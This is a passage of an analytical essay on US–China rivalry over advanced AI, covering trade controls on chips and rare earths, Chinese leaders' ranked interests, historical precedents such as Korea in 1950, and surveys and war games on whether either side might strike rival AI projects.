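Trump and Xi then agreed a truce. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its own controls to many more Chinese-owned companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its pause, but only until 10 January 2027. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to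 the United States is on hold until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licensing rules and a ban on exports to the American military remain in force.

A full Chinese ban would be closer to strangulation than the chip controls are, because factories need a steady supply of magnets, many keep only small stocks, and new processing plants take years to build. But the quantities are small enough to store. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so several years' supply would fit in a modest warehouse. Buying it in advance would cost a government very little, and one that failed to do so would be responsible for its own vulnerability.

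| Supply | Other sources | How long existing stocks help | How close a full cut-off would be to strangulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil for Japan, 1941 | Almost none, except by conquest | 10 to 24 months, by officials' estimates | Very close |
| Advanced AI chips for China | Huawei, rented computing, smuggling | Years, because chips keep working | Not close, unless its economy comes to depend on ever more AI |
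| Servicing of China's chipmaking machines | Chinese engineers, with difficulty | 12 to 18 months before output suffers | Closer, but mainly for the chip industry |
| Rare earths and magnets for the United States | A few mines and plants elsewhere | Weeks or months in many factories | Fairly close for some industries and weapons |

Each government can hurt the other by restricting trade, so both have a reason to avoid a complete cut-off. If the MATCH Act passed, for example, Beijing might respond by restricting minerals again. But the two sides renew their truce for two months at a time, which gives neither much confidence in future trade. Copeland would expect both to reduce their dependence on each other, and each may read the other's efforts as preparation for a conflict.

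### Would a strangled country attack data centres?

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor mainly to protect its advance on the oilfields. Similarly, a China that could buy no advanced chips might be more tempted to seize Taiwan, which makes most of them, than to attack data centres in Texas. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the Japanese precedent.

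Captured chip factories would be far less useful than captured oil wells, though. The factories need Dutch machines, American software, Japanese chemicals and thousands of Taiwanese engineers, and China couldn't count on any of these after an invasion. China might still want to deny the chips to the United States.

Bombing a rival's data centre wouldn't get China any chips or the United States any magnets. A government might sabotage its rival's AI projects to pressure it to lift its controls, but the rival could easily tighten them instead.

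## What Chinese leaders would lose

American chip controls hurt China's economy, but economic development comes only third in the best-known ranking of China's national priorities. Dai Bingguo, then a senior official in charge of foreign policy, gave this ranking of China's "core interests" at talks in Washington in July 2009. Chinese officials had used that phrase since 2003, at first mainly about Taiwan, for matters on which they would not compromise. According to *China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea* (Campbell, Meick and colleagues, 2013), Dai put the country's "basic systems" and national security first, sovereignty and territorial integrity second, and economic and social development third. A Chinese news report that China Digital Times (2009) translated gives the same order.

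In *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development*, Dai (2010) explained that the first item meant the political system, "namely the leadership of the Communist Party of China". So regime survival is at the top of his list and prosperity is at the bottom, while sovereignty and territory cover Taiwan and much of military defence. The list doesn't include primacy, and Dai wrote that China would never compete for supremacy and that its supposed wish to replace the United States was "simply a myth". He was trying to reassure China's neighbours, so this is weak evidence of what its leaders wanted. It is also 16 years old, from a time when China's output per person was only $3,800 a year, about 104th in the world.

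Dai called the list his personal understanding, and the government's 2011 white paper on peaceful development uses a different order, with state sovereignty first and the political system after national security, territory and reunification with Taiwan. Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012, gave a clearer ranking in 2014 when he introduced the "overall national security concept", which covers 11 kinds of security, from military to ecological. Political security, meaning the safety of the Party's rule and the socialist system, is the "root" of the others. Economic security is the "foundation", and military security is one of several supports.

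The Chinese government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) keeps "political security as its root", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. The white paper also opposes "overstretching the concept of national security". This is probably a complaint about American export controls, although the Chinese government itself counts at least 11 kinds of national security.

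### What the lists leave out

Chinese officials use core interests as a bargaining tool, so their lists of these interests are a poor guide to what they would fight over. Campbell and colleagues report that Beijing tries to get other governments to acknowledge its core interests in public. It succeeded in 2009, when a joint statement with President Obama included the phrase, but American negotiators kept it out of the next joint statement in 2011.

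Beijing also gains from being vague about its core interests. In April 2013 a foreign ministry spokesperson reportedly said that the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, were of course a core interest. In the ministry's published transcript, the dispute only "touches on" core interests. Campbell and colleagues think this ambiguity lets the government avoid looking weak at home without committing itself to a confrontation. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin also find that the boundaries of core interests are blurred. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Interests*, China's sovereignty interests under Xi have grown to include its claims in the South China Sea and state control over Chinese cyberspace. A popular American chatbot could therefore threaten sovereignty, the second item on Dai's list, as well as the first.

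von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, points out that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication. The 2025 one is specific about foreign threats and much vaguer about domestic ones, although domestic threats are what the Party says it worries about most. These texts are good evidence that the Party puts its own rule first. But nobody can tell from them how likely Xi thinks it is that an American AI would end that rule, or what risks he would take to prevent it.

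### Peaceful evolution and the Soviet collapse

In the 1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he hoped communist countries would change peacefully from within. Mao Zedong gave copies of Dulles's speeches to his colleagues in 1959, and the Party has warned against "peaceful evolution" ever since. In November 1989, five months after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, Deng Xiaoping told a foreign visitor that the West was waging a world war without gun smoke against socialist countries.

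Protesters then overthrew governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. The Party believed the United States was involved in these "colour revolutions" and later used the same term for the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. In a confidential 2013 document, it told officials to resist seven ideas it considered dangerous, including constitutional democracy, civil society and the Western view of journalism.

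This doctrine affects the earlier inequality's *u*, the chance that the rival would use its lead to inflict the loss. A Chinese leader who believes that Washington has been trying to remove the Party for 70 years will put *u* close to 1, whatever the current president says. But blaming foreigners for discontent also helps Chinese leaders justify repression, so they may believe the doctrine less firmly than they claim.

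In a December 2012 speech to officials, parts of which leaked, Xi said the Soviet Union collapsed because its communists had lost faith in their ideals and their party had lost control of the army. He complained that nobody was man enough to stand up and resist when the end came. The Chinese Communist Party has since made officials watch documentaries about the collapse, and Xi has repeatedly insisted that the army belongs to the Party.

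Xi's account of the Soviet collapse can support either war or caution. His contempt for leaders who gave up without a fight suggests that he would fight to keep power. However, he criticised them for failing to defend the Party at home, not for failing to attack the United States. If the Soviet Party fell because of its own weakness, the natural response to better American AI is tighter discipline, more censorship and a loyal army.

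### Xi, the Party and the country

Xi could lose power without the Party losing it, as other Chinese leaders have. Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who opposed the use of force in 1989, spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Xi has more enemies than Zhao did. His anti-corruption campaign sent powerful rivals to prison for life, and he has purged most of the generals he appointed to the commission that runs the armed forces. He abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has no obvious successor, so nobody knows how he could retire safely.

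| What happens | Xi | Senior Party officials | Most citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi falls, but the Party stays in power | Loses power and perhaps his freedom | Some fall with him, others are promoted | Notice a change of policy at most |
| The Party falls | Loses power and perhaps his life | Lose power, though some keep their wealth or join the new government | Might gain political freedom, might suffer years of disorder |
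| China stays second in AI, with its rule and deterrent safe | Loses part of his claim to have made China great again | Lose some prestige | Lose little while incomes rise |
| China's nuclear deterrent fails | Depends on Washington's restraint | Depend on Washington's restraint | Become exposed to attack or blackmail |

Senior officials might survive the fall of the Party better than Xi would. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former communists ran most of the 15 new states. Boris Yeltsin had been a senior Soviet communist, and Vladimir Putin had been a KGB officer. Some Chinese officials might therefore hesitate to risk a nuclear war to save the Party. But they would find it hard to stop Xi, who controls their careers and has removed many of the people who might have objected. Weeks found this kind of regime more likely to start conflicts.

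Chinese citizens would not necessarily welcome the Party's fall. After the Soviet Union collapsed, life expectancy for Russian men dropped by about six years between 1991 and 1994. China is less likely to break up than the Soviet Union was, because more than 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese, whereas only about half of Soviet citizens were Russian. But regions where ethnic minorities traditionally live make up about 60 per cent of China's land. The Party can therefore plausibly tell citizens that its fall would endanger the country's territory, and even people who dislike the Party may support it for that reason.

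### Could the Party live with second place?

The Party has stayed in power since 1949 without ever leading the world in technology, while the United States was far richer and better armed. Its rule also survived a famine in which tens of millions died. If its rule and its deterrent were safe, a permanent American lead in AI would leave it in a familiar position. Chinese incomes could keep rising, and most people would probably care more about that than about who had the best model.

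Xi's promise of global leadership and the Party's claim to Taiwan would make second place harder to accept. In 2017 Xi promised that China would become "a global leader in terms of composite national strength" by the middle of the century. The promise is important to the Party, but nobody could say Xi had broken it until he was in his nineties. Taiwan is more urgent. If American AI made it impossible for China to take the island by force, the Party would lose something it has tied to its legitimacy.

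Chinese leaders might also doubt that they would stay safe for long in second place. On the invented scale used earlier, a loss of rank alone counts as 20, which cannot justify a missile strike. The fall of the regime counts as 100, so if they think falling behind would also bring a 30 per cent chance of that, their expected loss rises by 30 to 50. A strike is then worth the risk if they think the United States is more than 40 per cent likely to gain such a lead and use it.

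China's leaders could probably tolerate second place, but only if they believed it would not lead to something worse. Nobody can guarantee that while a rival's AI lead might grow, so Beijing's expectations about AGI matter a great deal.

### How Beijing sees AGI

In 2017 China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, told officials to pay attention to developing "general artificial intelligence". This is also the Chinese term for AGI, but officials may mean something more modest by it. The newsletter High Capacity found that a Beijing city policy document on general AI hardly differs from ordinary AI policy. It covers computing power, data, models and applications, and does not mention a radical transformation of society.

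Xi's public remarks are similar. In 2018 he called AI a strategic technology. At a Politburo study session in April 2025 he said it brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he wanted research directed towards applications. Three months later he asked whether every province really needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars, which is how a leader might talk about an industry with excess capacity. That August the government set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. None of this suggests that he expects one country to gain a sudden and decisive lead.

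Some Chinese technology companies do aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so openly, and Xi met him in 2025. Officials are also more interested in AGI than Xi's remarks suggest. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* cites an expert assessment of Chinese scientific papers that confirmed China was working towards AGI, and a 2022 study that found "general AI" was part of the national strategy.

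China's focus on applications might even be a route to AGI. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, AGI projects in Wuhan expose AI to real-world problems in the hope of making it more general. An American official who saw only factory robots and traffic systems there might conclude that China was not pursuing AGI.

In August 2026 CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that it was a messy, still-changing mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. This is probably the best summary available, though it rests on the same public evidence, and a secret government project would not show up in municipal policy documents.

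If CNAS is right, Chinese leaders currently have little reason to attack American data centres. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take the idea of a decisive advantage seriously.

Scepticism is only partly reassuring, though. A government that doubted AGI was coming might ignore years of American progress and then suddenly become alarmed. By then it would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up, and its leaders would be making decisions about war with very little preparation.

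### Korea in 1950

Chinese leaders' most dangerous decision was to fight the United States in Korea in October 1950, when their regime was one year old. American troops had entered North Korea, whose government China supported. Zhou Enlai, the premier, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene, but Washington thought he was bluffing. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. Mao hesitated when Stalin delayed the air support he had promised, then sent his army across the border anyway.

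Mao told Zhou that if the Americans reached the Yalu river, China's border with Korea, reactionaries at home and abroad would grow bolder. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Allen Whiting argued in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) that Beijing was mainly defending its border. Chen Jian used newer Chinese sources in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) to argue that Mao also wanted the war to rally support for his revolution at home. In the same month as Mao's warning to Zhou, the Party began a violent campaign against its domestic enemies, and by its own count executed about 700,000 people.

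The Korean War is the best evidence that the Party will fight a nuclear power when it feels threatened. The war killed nearly 200,000 Chinese soldiers, according to the official count, but it kept American troops away from the Yalu. The threat then was an army marching towards China's border, and Mao thought he could beat it in the mountains. If a rival led in AI, Chinese leaders would be much less certain of the danger and would have no obvious way to win.

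### When China has used force over territory

China has also fought over its borders. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) finds that China used force in only six of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It usually fought when its position was weakening because a rival was occupying more of the disputed land or gaining the military advantage nearby. Growing strength seldom led it to attack, and it gained little land by fighting.

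The 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union shows how far China would go. On 2 March Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river. The Soviet Union had doubled the number of its infantry divisions in the region, and its troops had been patrolling aggressively for two years. After the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Chinese leaders worried even more that Moscow would exploit the turmoil of Mao's Cultural Revolution. Fravel thinks China attacked to show resolve while its position was deteriorating.

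The ambush led to the Soviet threats against China's nuclear sites later that year. China's leaders had been willing to shoot first at a superpower, but only over a small island, and they backed away when the danger grew.

If Fravel's pattern extended to AI, a growing American lead would make China more likely to act. The pattern may not extend, because China was reacting to soldiers on land it claimed, where it could send a clear message with a limited attack that did not threaten the rival's homeland. A strike on a data centre in Texas would be far more provocative. The pattern applies better to Taiwan, where AI could shift the local military balance and where China started crises in 1954, 1958 and 1995.

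### Compromise under pressure

Unrest at home has more often made China's leaders cautious. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel finds that China offered substantial compromises in 17 of 23 territorial disputes, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. It took 6 per cent of the land it disputed with Nepal and none of Afghanistan's Wakhan corridor.

Many of the offers came when the Party felt insecure, after the 1959 revolt in Tibet, the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen protests, and separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s. Fravel calls this "diversionary peace". A government facing a rebellion near its border needs its neighbours to deny the rebels shelter and supplies, and it may be willing to give up land in return. It may also want more trade, or fewer foreign quarrels while it deals with its opponents.

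| Type of dispute | Number | Disputes in which China offered a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 |

The last row seriously limits the finding. Fravel thinks China was unlikely to make concessions over Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan for any reason, because the Party had promised to reunify the country. Britain and Portugal eventually handed over the first two, so only Taiwan remains.

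In 1962 the same insecurity led to both compromise and war. China was recovering from the famine and still worried about Tibet. It signed border treaties with North Korea and Mongolia, giving up most of the disputed land, and opened talks with Pakistan. China had offered India a compromise in 1960, but in October 1962 it attacked India, which had been setting up military posts in disputed areas. Fravel finds that unrest did not cause Chinese attacks by itself, but made leaders more worried about losing ground to a rival.

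The years after 1989 are the closest precedent for a fear of American subversion. The Party had nearly lost control of its capital, communist governments were falling across Europe, and Deng believed the West was behind much of it. China responded by settling its border with the Soviet Union, improving relations with its neighbours and trying to keep its access to American markets. It was too weak to do much else, so today's stronger China might not behave the same way.

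In the cases Fravel studied, China's neighbours could also offer help, as Nepal could in controlling Tibet. But if Beijing thinks Washington is causing the trouble, Washington can help only by stopping. Beijing would have little reason to compromise unless it believed Washington would stop.

### Would fear for the regime lead to war?

On one reading of this evidence, Chinese leaders would risk a great deal to stop an American superintelligence, because the Party's rule comes first and they believe the United States wants to end it. This is Delaney's main reason for expecting China to act. Mao's decision in 1950 and Xi's scorn for the Soviet leaders who did not resist both support this reading. A ruler who cared only about his own survival would also lose no more from a nuclear war than from a revolution, so he might order a missile strike that had a one in ten chance of starting a war.

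But the same fear is a reason to avoid war. A war with the United States could destroy the Party far more quickly than an American lead in AI could, and even a limited defeat might encourage Xi's rivals. If this ruler thought the strike had a one-in-two chance of starting a major war, instead of one in ten, he should never order it, however little he cared about the Chinese people.

China's record fits the second reading better, at least in peacetime. Its leaders have usually responded to domestic insecurity with repression at home and compromise abroad. They have taken large military risks when a foreign army seemed to be approaching, and except in Korea they have mostly kept the fighting small. Delaney adds that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are so far outside normal practice that Beijing would have to rethink its whole foreign and military policy, and might do so too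 late to matter. Sabotage would need no such change, since governments already hack one another routinely.

A war over Taiwan would remove much of this restraint. China's leaders would already be facing the danger that had made them cautious, and a defeat could threaten their rule. Delaney points out that an attack on American data centres would then seem much less outlandish.

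## What American leaders would lose, and how the two sides differ

The American government also publishes rankings of its interests. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) puts the country's survival as an independent republic first, but links it to border control rather than to China's technology. One of the strategy's five "core, vital national interests" is for American technology and standards, including those in AI, to "drive the world forward". The pages on China carry the heading "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes". Prosperity, which came last on Dai Bingguo's list for China, is therefore close to the top in Washington.

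The strategy rejects the "ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States but aims to stop any other country from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published a few months earlier, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The two texts are consistent only if a country can dominate a technology without dominating the people who depend on it, and Chinese leaders may doubt that this is possible.

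The Pentagon's own strategy followed in January 2026. Its stated goal is not to dominate China or to "strangle or humiliate" it, according to Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the document does not mention Taiwan directly, but CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* finds that strong support for the island continues.

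None of this binds a president in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the National Security Strategy is as likely to be forgotten as to shape policy, partly because its drafters did not consult widely within the administration.

### If China led

The United States would have more to lose from falling to second place than China has from staying there, because it has built its alliances on being first. The National Security Strategy puts the American economy at $30 trillion and those of its allies and partners at another $35 trillion. More than half of that combined economy therefore belongs to countries that could leave the bloc, or at least stop following Washington's lead. Being first also saves the government money. Investors accept lower interest on American government bonds partly because the dollar is the world's main reserve currency. The government owes investors more than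 $30 trillion, so paying half a percentage point more in interest would eventually cost it over $150 billion a year.

A defeat over Taiwan could drive allies away much faster than a slow economic decline would. The island matters partly for its chip factories but mostly for its position between North-East and South-East Asia, according to a passage of the strategy that DefenseScoop quotes. In 2022 Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion. Taiwan usually survived, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of troops. If China had much better AI, the United States might suffer similar losses and still be defeated.

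The American economy now depends heavily on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market crash as large as the one in 2000 would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. If cheap Chinese models were better than American ones, investors might decide that AI data centres would never pay for themselves.

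Something like this happened on a small scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that seemed nearly as good as the best American ones and was far cheaper. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who wanted less regulation, told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", as TIME reports. Nvidia's shares recovered within months. A longer slump would hurt far more, but bombing Chinese data centres would not revive American share prices, and a war would push them down further.

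Interference in American politics would be harder to measure. The 2020 presidential election would have ended in an electoral college tie if about 43,000 votes in three states had gone the other way, so even weak persuasion could in theory decide a close contest. Fearon doubts that AI will upset the nuclear balance. He takes mass subversion more seriously, though he expects individuals and small groups to be capable of it as well as governments. The law also limits what Washington can block. But a government that won through Chinese interference would still face courts, states and another election. President Obama responded to Russia's 2016 interference by imposing sanctions and expelling 35 diplomats.

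In the extreme case, a Chinese lead would leave Americans vulnerable to attack at home. American officials have already found Chinese hackers inside power, water and transport systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model this capable, Beijing could have used it to get further into such systems. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the danger is real.

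An attack on the American nuclear deterrent would be much harder. China would have to find submarines across two oceans, and it would need years to build the means to do so. Under the National Security Strategy, no adversary should be able to "hold America at risk". But Moscow has been able to destroy American cities for more than 60 years, and American leaders have put up with that danger without fighting to end it.

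### A president can go home

An American president might lose an election if China won the AI race, while Xi could lose his freedom or his life if he fell from power. On Goemans's account, a safe retirement gives a president less reason to gamble.

But a president who can retire safely also has less to lose if an attack fails. Suppose he is certain to lose the next election if China stays ahead, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that. If the sabotage fails, he loses the election, as he would have without it. Losing office might count as 20 for him on the invented scale used earlier. Sabotage would then prevent an expected loss of 10 and add only 2 from the risk of war. A missile strike would also prevent an expected loss of 10, but its one-in-ten chance of a major war would add 10. A president who cared only about his job might therefore approve covert attacks but would gain nothing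 from open ones.

Presidents also care about more than their jobs. In 1949 Republicans accused Harry Truman's administration of having "lost" China to communism. Remembering this, Lyndon Johnson said privately in 1963 that he would not be the president who saw South-East Asia go the same way. His pride led him into a long war in Vietnam, where he sent more than half a million troops despite his own doubts. But he avoided war with China, by then a nuclear power, and restricted bombing near its border because he feared it would join in as it had in Korea. After leaving office, he retired to his ranch in Texas.

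Ideology could have a similar effect on a president who believed that a Chinese lead would mean dictatorship everywhere. The threat of losing an election may also restrain some presidents less than others. Donald Trump, for example, has already won the two elections the constitution allows.

Leaving office may also be less safe than it used to be. Prosecutors brought four criminal cases against Trump after his first term, and a president who expected prison would have more reason to gamble. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity for official acts, which would probably cover an order to attack a data centre.

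### Would Americans support striking first?

Public opinion might not restrain a president much. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) described to Americans and Britons an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and had refused to stop. They randomly varied whether people were told it was a democracy. About half the Americans supported bombing its nuclear sites if it was an autocracy, and about 11 percentage points fewer did if it was an otherwise identical democracy. People saw the democracy as less threatening and had more moral doubts about attacking it, but China, as an autocracy, would not benefit from either view.

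But the country in this experiment was about to get its first bomb and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Many people would probably answer differently if told that the target already had hundreds of warheads.

Some Americans would accept huge numbers of enemy casualties. In 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people to choose between a ground invasion of Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. But in the scenario Iran had started the war by attacking an American ship, so the result is evidence about revenge and ending a war rather than striking first. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* casts doubt on whether the public would strongly support a preventive strike.

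People also seem to judge an attack by the kind of weapon. Researchers who independently varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success found that Americans preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, when the other two factors were equal. A president who wanted to damage a Chinese AI project would therefore meet the least public resistance by hacking it. Similar experiments in Brazil and China found that UN approval affected support for using force more than whether the target was a democracy did, but the United States and China can each veto UN approval of an attack on themselves.

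There seems to be almost no evidence on strikes against AI. One tiny pilot, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, recruited 42 people from a chat group for readers of LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk. About half of them imagined being president and learning that a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's armed forces. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38 per cent authorised it. That is about eight people, so even among similar readers the true share could be roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Those who had read the scenario also rated cooperation somewhat more likely. For example, they gave a joint pause in AI development a 19 per cent chance, compared with 13 per cent in the other group.

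RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a much larger survey, about leadership instead of war. Of 2,000 Americans, 72 per cent rated the importance of leading the world in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37 per cent gave it ten. Their ratings of concern about a Chinese lead were almost identical. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China leading, so RAND suggests that the worry is mostly about China in general. The survey included no question about what respondents would give up to stay ahead.

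### Crisis games

Games give some idea of how officials and experts might argue about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the American president. The players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

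The players disagreed mainly about whether reaching superhuman AI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. These disagreements were about both the chance that a lead would be decisive (*q* in the earlier inequality) and which loss mattered most.

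The British-designed game Intelligence Rising has produced more violent results. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading country from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Cutting off chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. But the rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, even if the players disagree.

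Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the government began similar exercises in 2022, modelling an AI race by playing American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room. The results are classified. CNAS now wants an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The think tank's suggestion that Washington consider striking Chinese data centres was widely criticised as reckless, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

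Neither surveys nor games can establish how likely a president would be to attack. People answering a survey have not heard leaders argue about the strike for weeks, and might change their minds if they did. Game players know that nobody will die, and American experts playing Chinese leaders may reproduce American ideas about China. Six runs are also too few for a reliable percentage. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". They are most useful for showing which beliefs lead people to recommend force.

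### Who would run the greater risk?

The two countries' possible losses differ most in the first row of the table.

| Stake | What the United States would lose if China led | What China would lose if the United States led | How fast? | Reversible? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime survival | Perhaps a fair election; the constitution would probably survive | Perhaps the Party's rule, especially in a crisis | Slow damage, or a collapse within days | An election yes, the Party's fall hardly ever | A president and his party; Xi and the whole ruling elite |
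| Primacy and alliances | First place, and allies who doubted its protection | The hope of first place | Years | Sometimes, by catching up | The government and allies; mainly China's leaders |
| Taiwan | A partner, chip supplies and much of its position in Asia | The hope of taking the island by force | Weeks in a war, otherwise years | Not easily after an invasion; China could otherwise wait | Soldiers on both sides and above all the Taiwanese; in China also the Party |
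| Prosperity | Share values, AI sales, perhaps mineral supplies | Chips and chipmaking services | Days for a crash, months or years for the rest | Usually | Shareholders and workers; Chinese technology firms |
| Military defence | Its deterrent, after a huge Chinese build-up | Its deterrent, probably sooner because its arsenal is smaller | Years of preparation, then perhaps suddenly | Yes, with early warning | Everyone |

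In a crisis, these losses would affect each side's resolve, meaning how large a risk of war it would accept to get its way.

**If the United States led**, China would probably have the greater resolve. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders put the loss of rank at 20 and the chance that the Party would later fall at 30. Avoiding a total loss of 50 would justify up to a 50 per cent risk of a war whose harm they put at 100. The United States might lose only 10 if it could stop its project and stay level with China. But Washington could not be sure of staying level, because China is seven to nine months behind and an American pause longer than that might let China take the lead. American resolve would rise as soon as officials realised this.

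**If China led**, the United States would probably care more than China. It would lose 20 from losing its primacy, and another 10 if it saw a one in ten chance that China would eventually disable its deterrent. China would be giving up a first place it had never held before and returning to a position in which the Party has survived since 1949. Prospect theory suggests that Americans might also be readier to take risks because they would be defending something they already had. The gap would narrow if Xi thought that leading in AI was the only way to make his regime safe.

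**If the leading country attacked to keep its lead**, the victim would probably have the greater resolve, whichever country it was, because it would have been hit on its own territory and would fear further strikes, while the attacker would be protecting an advantage. Japan's leaders thought the Americans would not fight a long war over Asia, but after Pearl Harbor, Congress voted for war with only one member against. The Party would find it just as hard to leave a strike unanswered after decades of promising that foreigners would never humiliate China again. The victim's resolve would matter less if the leading country could already disarm it.

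### Does China have more at stake?

People who say that China has more at stake usually mean that its rulers could lose everything while American leaders would lose only status. That reasonably describes the crisis in which the United States leads, but it assumes American leaders care fairly little about status.

American leaders have often talked about primacy as if it were survival. In 1950 NSC-68, a secret government paper on the Soviet Union, warned that the republic and civilisation itself might be destroyed. In 1961 Kennedy risked nuclear war over West Berlin, a city of about two million people that Western troops could not have held. He thought allies would stop trusting the United States if he gave it up. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that a world in which China could outcompete the United States in AI should be "unacceptable to any American". If American leaders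 counted losing primacy as 60 instead of 20, they would accept more risk when facing a Chinese lead than Chinese leaders would when facing an American one.

This is a serious objection, but such talk doesn't commit anyone to act. Sacks was arguing against AI regulation, and companies use the same language when they want permits or subsidies. China overtook the United States in manufacturing and shipbuilding without a war. The American record suggests that presidents will risk a lot for allies under direct military threat, and much less to protect their country's rank. A Chinese AI lead would resemble a direct military threat only once it had produced weapons.

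The other objection is that each side may misjudge how much the other cares. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the National Security Strategy describes the relationship with China almost entirely in economic terms, while Beijing clearly sees it differently. An American official who thought of AI as a contest for markets might expect China to back down when Chinese leaders believed their survival was at stake. A Chinese official who read that the United States no longer sought to dominate the world might expect Washington to back down too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that either country might fear being subjugated if it thought the other was close to superintelligence.

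Suppose each government would accept a 50 per cent risk of war but thinks the other would accept only 20 per cent. Each expects the other to back down at 20 per cent, so both let the risk rise past that point. They may not discover their mistake until the risk is close to 50 per cent.

In an essay for Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Such a race could help each side judge what the other's AI can do, but it would help them less in judging what the other side would fight for.

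Both mistakes happened in Korea in 1950. In January the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defensive line in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, with Stalin's and Mao's approval, and the United States went to war within days. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but all three communist leaders had reason to think Washington did not care enough about South Korea to fight for it. That autumn Washington likewise underestimated China's willingness to fight and sent its army towards the Yalu.

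## Whether promises could make the loss smaller

Governments can misjudge a rival's intentions as badly as its resolve. A Chinese leader who is sure that the United States will gain a large lead still has to guess whether an American president would use it to inflict the loss. The leader's estimate of that chance is *u* in the earlier inequality. If the United States promised not to inflict the loss, and Beijing believed the promise, *u* would fall even if the lead stayed the same.

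| Stake | What the leading country could promise | What the other would still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Regime survival | Not to overthrow its government, openly or covertly | Some loyalty, if citizens admired the richer country |
| Military defence | Not to attack, disarm or blackmail it | The ability to protect itself if the promise failed |
| Prosperity | Not to cut off supplies or AI services | Sales and industries |
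| Primacy | To share technology or consult it about the world's rules | Most of its rank |

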